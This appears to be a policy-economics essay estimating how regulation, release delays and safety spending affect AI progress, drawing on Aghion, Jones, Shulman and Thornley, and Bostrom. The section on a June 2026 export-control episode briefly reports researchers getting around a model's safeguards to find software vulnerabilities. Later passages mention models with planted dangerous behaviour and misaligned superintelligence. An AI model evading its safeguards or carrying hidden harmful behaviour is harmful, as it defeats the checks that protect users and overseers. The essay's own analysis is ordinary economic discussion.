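*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies how regulation affects innovation by comparing companies within France. This is more reliable than comparing strict countries with lenient ones, which differ in many other ways. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative, among other duties. A company with 49 employees can avoid these duties by not growing.

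Aghion and colleagues used patents to measure innovation at 182,347 companies between 1994 and 2007. The typical company had about 20 employees. Larger companies are usually more likely to have a patent, but the share with a patent drops suddenly just below 50 employees, where growing would trigger the rules.

That drop could have other causes, so they ran a second test on 20,640 manufacturers that export. They looked at what companies did when foreign demand for their products rose, as when a carmaker that already sold to China benefited from the boom in Chinese demand. To keep a company's own success out of the measure of demand, they counted each foreign market's imports from everywhere except France. Companies generally patented more when demand rose, but the increase was much smaller for those with 45 to 49 employees.

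To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues fitted a model of economic growth to these patterns. They estimated that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6% and causes a welfare loss of at least 2.2% of consumption. Most of the lost innovation comes from companies already above the threshold, which invest less than they otherwise would, so the total depends on the growth model as well as on the dip in the data.

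The rules reduced minor innovations but not radical ones, which Aghion and colleagues identified by later citations and by the novelty of a patent's text. They argue that a company that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention big enough to take it well past 50 employees. They also cite research on labour law with different results. A comparison of multinational companies' subsidiaries found that job protection reduced radical innovation but didn't affect minor innovation, and two studies of US states found that job protection increased innovation.

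There is no good reason to expect frontier AI to lose the same 5.7% of its progress, which would be 0.8 index points a year, or about three weeks of progress. The leading AI developers are far too big to avoid a law by staying small. They also compete to build the strongest model, which gives them a reason to keep investing that a small French manufacturer may not have. Patents are also a poor measure of progress at companies that keep their best methods secret.

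The mechanism in the French case applies to AI better than the number does. A company just below a legal threshold has a reason to stay there, which matters more for challengers than for leaders. If AI rules, like the French ones, mainly discouraged minor improvements, users would lose some useful products, but the capabilities that people worry about most would arrive almost as soon as they would without the rules.

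The EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison in one way, because it applies to software. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, and found that the regulation drove out about a third of the available apps and that launches of new apps fell by half. The effect is much bigger than in the French study, but the estimate relies mainly on comparing the app market before and after the regulation, so other changes in the market may explain part of it.

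Many app makers are so small that working out how to comply may cost more than their app is worth, especially if it earns only a few hundred dollars a year. A company that has spent a billion dollars on a model won't abandon it because of that cost. The app study is therefore better evidence of the harm a policy could do to small companies that build products on AI models, and so to diffusion, than of the harm it could do to frontier research.

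### State laws and the EU AI Act

Three US states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework explaining how they will handle catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers large frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They will also have to publish frameworks, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this audit requirement as a first for a state law.

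None of these duties makes a developer wait a fixed time before releasing a model, so the direct delay is probably close to zero. The main cost is staff time and, in Illinois, auditors' fees. Suppose a hypothetical developer hires 20 people at $500,000 a year each to write frameworks, report incidents and deal with auditors. The $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a company just above New York's threshold, but 0.02% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. As in France, the burden is heaviest just above the threshold. Still, a company with revenue of $490 million is unlikely to turn customers away for long to stay below the threshold and save $10 million.

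New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, so in this example a company would save money by breaking the law once and paying the fine. Most developers may comply anyway, to protect their reputation or avoid larger fines later, but any estimate of compliance spending depends on an assumption about how many will. If the 20 people hired are safety researchers who would otherwise be testing models, the law also reduces safety, and that loss should be counted under catastrophic risk rather than innovation.

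The laws also overlap. A developer that already publishes a framework in California can presumably reuse most of it in New York, so the second law adds much less cost than it would have on its own. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Rules for Robots* recommends that governments judge AI rules by the standard US method for analysing regulations, which is to show that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives and rank them. For Illinois, a fair ranking would assume that SB 53 already applies. The main extra cost would then be the audits, and the main extra benefit would be whatever the auditors catch.

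The EU AI Act is different because many of its duties depend on how people use AI. Its "high-risk" category, which includes systems that screen job applicants, has little to do with catastrophic risk in the sense used here. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties that now start in December 2027 had been due to start in August 2026, so the companies affected gained 16 months.

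The postponement saves compliance spending and may speed up adoption, but it probably does very little to make the best models more capable. Companies also can't recover what they had already spent preparing for 2026, and some may have dropped projects because they expected the duties to apply. An analyst who starts counting on the day a law takes effect would miss both the early spending and the dropped projects.

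### Nineteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government delayed access to particular models, and the length of the delay in days is easy to measure. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States.

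Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Lawfare, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

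The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which is equivalent to 0.7 index points at a rate of 14 points a year. Comparing model scores gives a similar result. The best available score fell by 0.8 points, from 162.5 for Fable 5 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro, the best model people could still use. Both estimates of the loss are much smaller than the uncertainty about either model's score.

Losing access to a finished model mainly reduces diffusion, since Anthropic could keep developing the next one. But the order may have slowed research too. Tech Policy Press quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowing Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, which suggests that they had lost access. The number of days doesn't measure how many people lost access or what they would have done with the model.

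Some of the harm to innovation also continued after 1 July. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests, and found that it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Whether the order made anyone safer is a separate question. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the 19 days added little safety, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

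OpenAI's delay that summer is harder to date. In late June the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped to release it a "couple of weeks later". After the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the model, OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). If OpenAI would otherwise have launched in late June, the delay was about two weeks.

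Those two weeks did not hold back the top score on the Epoch index, because the strongest version of GPT-5.6 scored 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. People who wanted the new model because it was faster, cheaper or better at their particular job would still have been worse off.

Some critics worried about greater damage. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that such restrictions risk undercutting Trump's pro-innovation strategy for winning the global AI race. If the withdrawal led customers to leave American companies for good, 19 days would badly understate the damage.

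The long-run effect on innovation depends on whether the government keeps delaying models and how developers adapt. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already describes the government's approach as a de facto licensing system. Suppose the government held every new model for 19 days. If developers kept working during each hold, the public would get each model 19 days late. But if they couldn't start on the next model until the hold ended, six releases a year would set progress back 114 days, almost a third of a year. Developers could shorten the holds by letting the government test models before they are ready for release. Anthropic has promised such early access for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so its next models may be delayed for less time than Fable 5 was.

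## How much risk is faster growth worth, and how much should be spent to reduce it?

Someone who demands a one-percentage-point cut in risk for each month of delay needs a reason to choose that number rather than a tenth of a point or ten points. Economists usually base such choices on how people trade money against their own risk of death. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has applied this approach to AI in two papers, one on how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth and the other on how much it should spend to reduce that risk.

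### When to switch off the AI

Suppose an AI makes the economy grow much faster, but might kill everyone in any year that it runs. How long should society run it? Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the working paper behind his 2024 article, uses these symbols:

- T is the number of years that society runs the AI.
- g is the yearly growth rate while the AI runs, which he sets at 10%.
- δ is the yearly chance that the AI kills everyone. He tries 1% and 2%, and says that he made both up.
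- c is consumption per person, starting at c₀.
- u(c) is the utility (wellbeing) that a person gets from a year at that level of consumption. Being dead counts as zero.

Running the AI for T years raises consumption to c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society chooses T, finds out immediately whether it has survived, and if so consumes c every year from then on. With N people and a discount rate of ρ, expected welfare is

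e^(−δT) × N × u(c) / ρ.

N and ρ scale every option equally, so they don't affect the choice of T.

One more year of AI adds g × c to each person's consumption, and each extra unit is worth u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. But that year also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. Society should keep going as long as the gain is at least as big as the expected loss:

g × c × u′(c) ≥ δ × u(c).

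Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) gives the rule

v(c) ≤ g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is about 6 today.

If the AI carries a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, and society should run it until people are rich enough that v, the value of a year of life, has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below v, so society should never switch the AI on.

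How long it takes v to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula,

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. The number γ measures risk aversion, and ū is a constant that he sets so that v is 6 today. If today's consumption counts as 1, log utility gives v = 6 + log c. For v to reach 10, log c has to reach 4, which means a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, v = 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 once consumption is only 57% higher. The table shows the results for a 1% yearly risk.

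| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption multiplied by | Years of running the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Doubling consumption from 1 to 2 raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and the next doubling raises it to 6.75, but it never reaches 7. Because extinction would take away everything people have, they have more to lose as they get richer. They also gain less from each further doubling, so they stop sooner.

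For the same reason, rich and poor people should disagree about AI. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the US average, and 13 years to someone who consumes twice the average. At a 2% yearly risk, only the poorer person would want to run the AI for a while. At 1%, the average American would too, but the richer person still wouldn't. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones also worries that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

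Jones's rule also implies an exchange rate between risk and delay. At today's consumption, a month of 10% growth is worth about (10%/12)/6, or 0.14 percentage points of extinction risk. That is far below the half point or full point per month that the two people in the invented example demanded. Someone who used this rate would choose the one-year pause from that table of six policies. But the calculation assumes that people lose only consumption from a month's delay.

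### How risk-averse are people?

In his *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates γ from how the value of life changes with income. Studies find that when people's income rises by 10%, the amount they would pay to avoid a given risk of death rises by about 5% to 10%. In Jones's formula, this implies a γ between roughly 0.3 and 0.8, well below the values of 2 and 3 at which society is cautious.

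This objection is serious because the cautious results depend on γ, but a lower γ has very strange consequences. If γ is 0.8 and the yearly risk is 1%, utility eventually grows at 2% a year, while the chance of surviving to enjoy it falls by only 1% a year. The formula then implies that society should never switch the AI off, even though humanity would almost certainly die out. The studies compare people with ordinary incomes, so applying their results to a 55-fold rise in consumption is a large extrapolation. The absurd result suggests that the formula fails at these extremes, whatever the right γ is for everyday decisions.

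The risk estimates are no more reliable. Lashkari lists several reasons to distrust surveys of AI researchers, including overconfidence and the way questions are framed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm humans. Someone who doubts this can use a smaller δ in the same model, which makes it worth running the AI for longer.

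### Longer lives

An AI that can speed up growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones allows for this in another model, where society decides once and for all whether to adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately (a "singularity"), and the death rate may fall to 0.5%, raising life expectancy to 200. Adopting AI also has a one-time probability δ of killing everyone.

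Society should adopt AI if (1 − δ) times welfare with AI exceeds welfare without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI).

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
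| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Even infinite consumption isn't worth much risk if γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 7, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven (14%) risk to get it if the economy would otherwise never grow. Ordinary growth would provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

In Jones's model, living longer is worth far more than faster growth. He discounts future welfare partly because people die, and halving the death rate lowers his overall discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. This makes a steady stream of utility worth a third more, so people should accept an extinction risk of up to 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, even if nobody gets any richer. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction risk as being "in the same units" because his model counts only the total chance of dying, whether from cancer or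 AI.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate and γ is 2, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves deaths, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. The discount rates in that case are 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so a steady stream of utility is worth 11 times as much with AI. Part of this effect comes from holding the birth rate constant, which makes the population grow faster forever when fewer people die. But even with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 50% if AI doubled everyone's lifespan and future people counted fully. Whether future people should count fully is a moral question that economics can't settle.

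The figures of 25% to 30% apply only to a choice between adopting AI now and giving it up forever, while a testing law or a year's pause would just postpone it. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a month's delay raises each person's risk of dying by 0.04 percentage points. Adding the 0.14 points for lost growth brings the total to a little under 0.2 points. So someone who would accept a 29% risk rather than never have AI should still wait a month if waiting lowers that risk by 0.2 points.

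### Growth without AI, and a pause

In Jones's model of how long to run the AI, growth stops as soon as society switches it off, which makes stopping look like a very large loss. Tom Houlden extended the model to let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and to spread the risk over time. With nearly log utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cut the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. In another case, society would no longer run the AI at all. The extension made less difference when AI raised growth to 30%, because 2% is a poor substitute.

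Houlden also tested a six-month pause before switching on an AI that raises growth to 30%. He assumed that safety research during the pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only when γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the best case, it raised the value of the future by 3.27%. In some other cases, it lowered that value by about 0.4%.

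A pause helps only when people are not very risk-averse. When γ is 2, society under Jones's rule runs this AI for only about five years, with a total risk of about 5%. Cutting that risk by a tenth lowers it by only half a percentage point, which isn't enough to make up for the half-year's wait. With nearly log utility, society runs the AI for decades and faces a far larger total risk, so the same proportional cut saves many more lives.

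When Houlden let society choose the length of the pause, his original table showed no pause in many cases. In August 2025 he announced that a coding error had produced these results and that the corrected code finds it best to pause in some of them, so the original table is not evidence against pausing. The result also depends heavily on how fast safety improves. If the yearly risk falls by 10% for each year of waiting, reducing it from 1% to 0.27% takes a 13-year pause. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers the choice of launch date in much more detail.

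### The price of a 1% risk

Jones's other paper starts from the value of a statistical life, the sum a population would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

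Governments estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people directly or by observing what they do. As examples of such behavior, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives the higher pay people get for dangerous jobs and the price they pay for smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. The figure describes how people treat small risks, so it doesn't mean that someone would accept $10 million to be killed.

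Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies the figure to a 1% chance that AI kills everyone:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person.

US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to remove the whole risk. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is roughly 6% to 12% of income each year. This calculation excludes future generations.

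Jones compares this with Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so similar spending might be justified. Jones acknowledges that the pandemic was fairly short and that few people think 4% was the best amount. He and two colleagues had earlier estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

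The comparison does show that a rich country will accept large losses to save lives. Lashkari points out, however, that Covid was clearly killing people and that the cost of fighting it was well defined. He considers the danger from AI more speculative, and what the money would buy less clear. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are more predictable, and the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on it.

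### How much would the money achieve?

Willingness to pay $100,000 to remove a risk doesn't justify spending $100,000 on something that barely reduces it. Jones's full model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. A person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest. AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of T years, with a probability δ(x) that falls as spending rises. Survivors enjoy V, the utility of the rest of their lives, which the person discounts by a factor β. The person chooses x to maximise

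u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V.

At the best level of spending, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life in years of consumption).

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and a risk of 1%, Jones gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. In slides from July 2025, he got the same 1.8% with η at 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. He calls both sets of inputs rough lower bounds, and neither comes from data on what safety spending has achieved.

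For the detailed version, Jones writes the risk as

δ(x) = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(years of GDP spent)].

In this formula, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending a full year's GDP would remove. In his main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and the period lasts ten years. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

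| Assumption | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a life $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

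Spending is lower when safety research is ineffective, and also when it is very effective, because a very effective programme removes most of the risk cheaply.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's summary that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

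However, these percentages are inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life that Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. That spending lowers each person's risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life, so nobody who valued their life at that amount should agree to pay for it.

The formula appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when calculating the cost. If the cost covered all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case would be zero, because even the first dollar would bring only about 40 cents of benefit. The best amount would also be zero in far more than a third of the simulations.

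The argument for spending still holds after this correction if the risk is higher or the research is more effective. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and his other assumptions unchanged, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. Spending his minimum of 1% of GDP for ten years would cost each person about $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.085 percentage points. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, that is less than a tenth of the risk.

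### Shulman and Thornley's case

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with standard government methods. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider those caused by nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using published estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

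They propose a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, better laboratory security, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of at most 9 billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so the package lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
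2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even with pessimistic assumptions. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 points more realistic than 0.1. Using 0.5, a higher value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

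Shulman and Thornley offer this argument as a replacement for the longtermist one, in which extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Many people reject that premise. They say a government that accepted it would have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut Social Security or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters wouldn't support that for long. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist approach.

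Their case for AI spending is weaker than these totals suggest. The measures they list cost about $320 billion, most of it for preventing pandemics and at most $10 billion for AI, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI spending were wasteful. But under the same pessimistic assumptions, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk of global catastrophe by only 0.0015 percentage points, or about 1 in 65,000.

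The 0.1-point figure is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit the evidence. In Jones's main case, the first $400 billion would lower the risk of death by only about 0.0045 points, a twelfth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. The estimates differ because Shulman and Thornley picked measures they expect to be cost-effective, while Jones's formula describes the effect of spending a whole year's GDP. The first few billion dollars of safety research could easily do far more good per dollar than the average dollar of such a large programme.

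### Is extinction just everyone dying?

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small, separate risks, such as a 1-in-10,000 chance that a worker falls off a roof. Scaling that value up to cover extinction is questionable for two reasons.

One problem with the $100,000 calculation is that it assumes willingness to pay rises in proportion to the risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10% chance of death would then be worth $1 million to each person, or about 12 years of GDP per head, which most people could never pay. Willingness to pay can't keep rising in proportion because each remaining dollar matters more to people as they give up more income. Jones's full model accounts for this because marginal utility rises as consumption falls.

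The other problem is that Jones's models treat a certain loss of 10% of the population the same as a 10% chance that everyone dies, since each person faces a 10% chance of death in both cases. He says many people would not treat the two as equal, and that this could justify more caution. Lashkari also questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

The acceptable risk could depend heavily on how much worse the end of humanity would be than the loss of everyone's own future. In Jones's model, society should accept a 25% extinction risk if AI would halve the death rate without making anyone richer. That would fall to 14% if the end of humanity were twice as bad as the loss of everyone's own future, and to 3% if it were ten times as bad. People's choices about smoke alarms and dangerous jobs can't show how much worse it would be, because those choices never put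 humanity at risk.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) formally distinguishes the risk of one's own death from the risk of human extinction. People can partly or fully hedge against their own death by having children, but children are no protection against extinction. The paper also finds that the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, and that acknowledging the danger reduces their incentive to prevent it, even though the lack of a hedge might seem to justify spending more on prevention. Someone who thinks the world may end in ten years has less reason to invest in anything whose benefits come later.

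Valuing a catastrophe only by the deaths it causes also leaves out disasters that people survive, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of political power, which Lashkari mentions. Jones's calculation would count no loss from a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody.

### The unmeasured return on safety research

Official estimates of the value of a life range from $7 million to $16.5 million, which changes the answer by perhaps a factor of two or three. The effectiveness of safety research is far more uncertain. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk.

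Gan's own model gives much better returns than Jones's main case. One of Gan's scenarios moves computing power from customers to safety research, with more moved early on, and leaves capability research unchanged. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of AI services, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Jones's main case also removes about a third of the risk, but the country spends about 19 months of GDP to do it.

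This enormous difference in cost comes from assumptions rather than experimental results. Gan's productivity figure again rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Jones chose plausible round numbers for his values. Better measurements could make a government's decision much easier. For instance, researchers could record how many more models with planted dangerous behaviour a safety team catches when its budget doubles.

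A cautious government might also refuse to rely on an average of the estimates. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, where people who can't settle on a probability prepare for the worst one they find plausible. In Jones's model of how long to run the AI, a government that thought the yearly risk was between 1% and 2% would then act as if it were 2% and never switch the AI on, even with log utility.

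Safety spending is also hard to separate from the speed of AI development. Jones treats them as separate decisions, but Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect development too. He put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, so Jones's minimum would have meant spending as much on safety as on AI itself. Safety research would need many of the same chips and engineers as capability research. Jones has suggested paying for safety research with a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The tax would make large training runs more expensive, so it would probably slow capability progress too.

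## When is it worth delaying advanced AI?

If advanced AI could cure diseases, delaying it would cost lives. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose an advanced AI would either prevent all of those deaths or kill everyone. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8.2 billion. To save more existing lives than it costs, the delay must cut the risk of extinction by at least

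60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points,

or about 0.06 points per month. The year-long pause in the invented table of six policies cut the risk by ten points, almost 14 times as much as this calculation requires.

AI probably wouldn't prevent every death, and the less it would do, the easier a delay is to justify.

| What a successful AI would do | Risk reduction needed to justify a year's delay |
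|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.73 points |
| Prevent half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | 0.07 points |
| Give everyone ten more years | 0.15 points |

The last row counts years of life instead of lives. Each person who dies during the delay misses out on ten extra years, while the average person would lose about 50 in an extinction (the 40 they had left, plus the extra ten).

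The required reduction in risk also falls when the AI is very dangerous, because some of the people who die during the delay would have been killed by the AI anyway. At a 20% extinction risk, only four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the required reduction drops from 0.73 to about 0.6 percentage points. Slow adoption of new treatments makes less difference than one might expect. If hospitals took ten years to adopt AI's cures, a one-year delay would move the whole process back a year, and as many people would miss out because of the delay as if hospitals had adopted the cures at once.

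### Now or never

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) treats the question in much more detail. It considers only the interests of people alive today and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

The simplest version is a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom takes the average person to have about 40 years left. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which means a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

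(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

As with Jones's choice between adopting AI now and giving it up forever, this limit says very little about when to launch.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table shows how long the model recommends waiting.

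| Yearly fall in risk | 5% starting risk | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

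Long delays are most worthwhile when the starting risk is high and research progress is slow but still worth waiting for. Waiting usually isn't worth it if research makes almost no progress, and only a short wait is needed to remove most of the danger if research is very fast.

The model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, because a constant 2.5% risk of death gives people 40 more years on average. When the risk falls by 10% a year, the formula gives 18.6%. At a starting risk of 20%, a year of research removes about two points. Waiting that year kills 2.5% of people, four fifths of whom would have survived the launch, which is also about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel,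 so the model recommends waiting only eight months.

But 2.5% is more than three times the share of people who actually die each year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so far fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model assumes. With the actual death rate of 0.73%, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is roughly ten years instead of eight months, even allowing for a rising death rate as today's population ages. With safety progress of 50% a year, the wait rises from 2.6 years to a little over four. The correction matters most at moderate risks and moderate rates of progress, which many people would consider the most realistic.

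### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds three complications. The next table shows their effect when safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. The second column compares launching now with never launching, and its last three figures follow from Bostrom's formulas.

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Wait at 20% starting risk | Wait at 50% starting risk |
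|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less per year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

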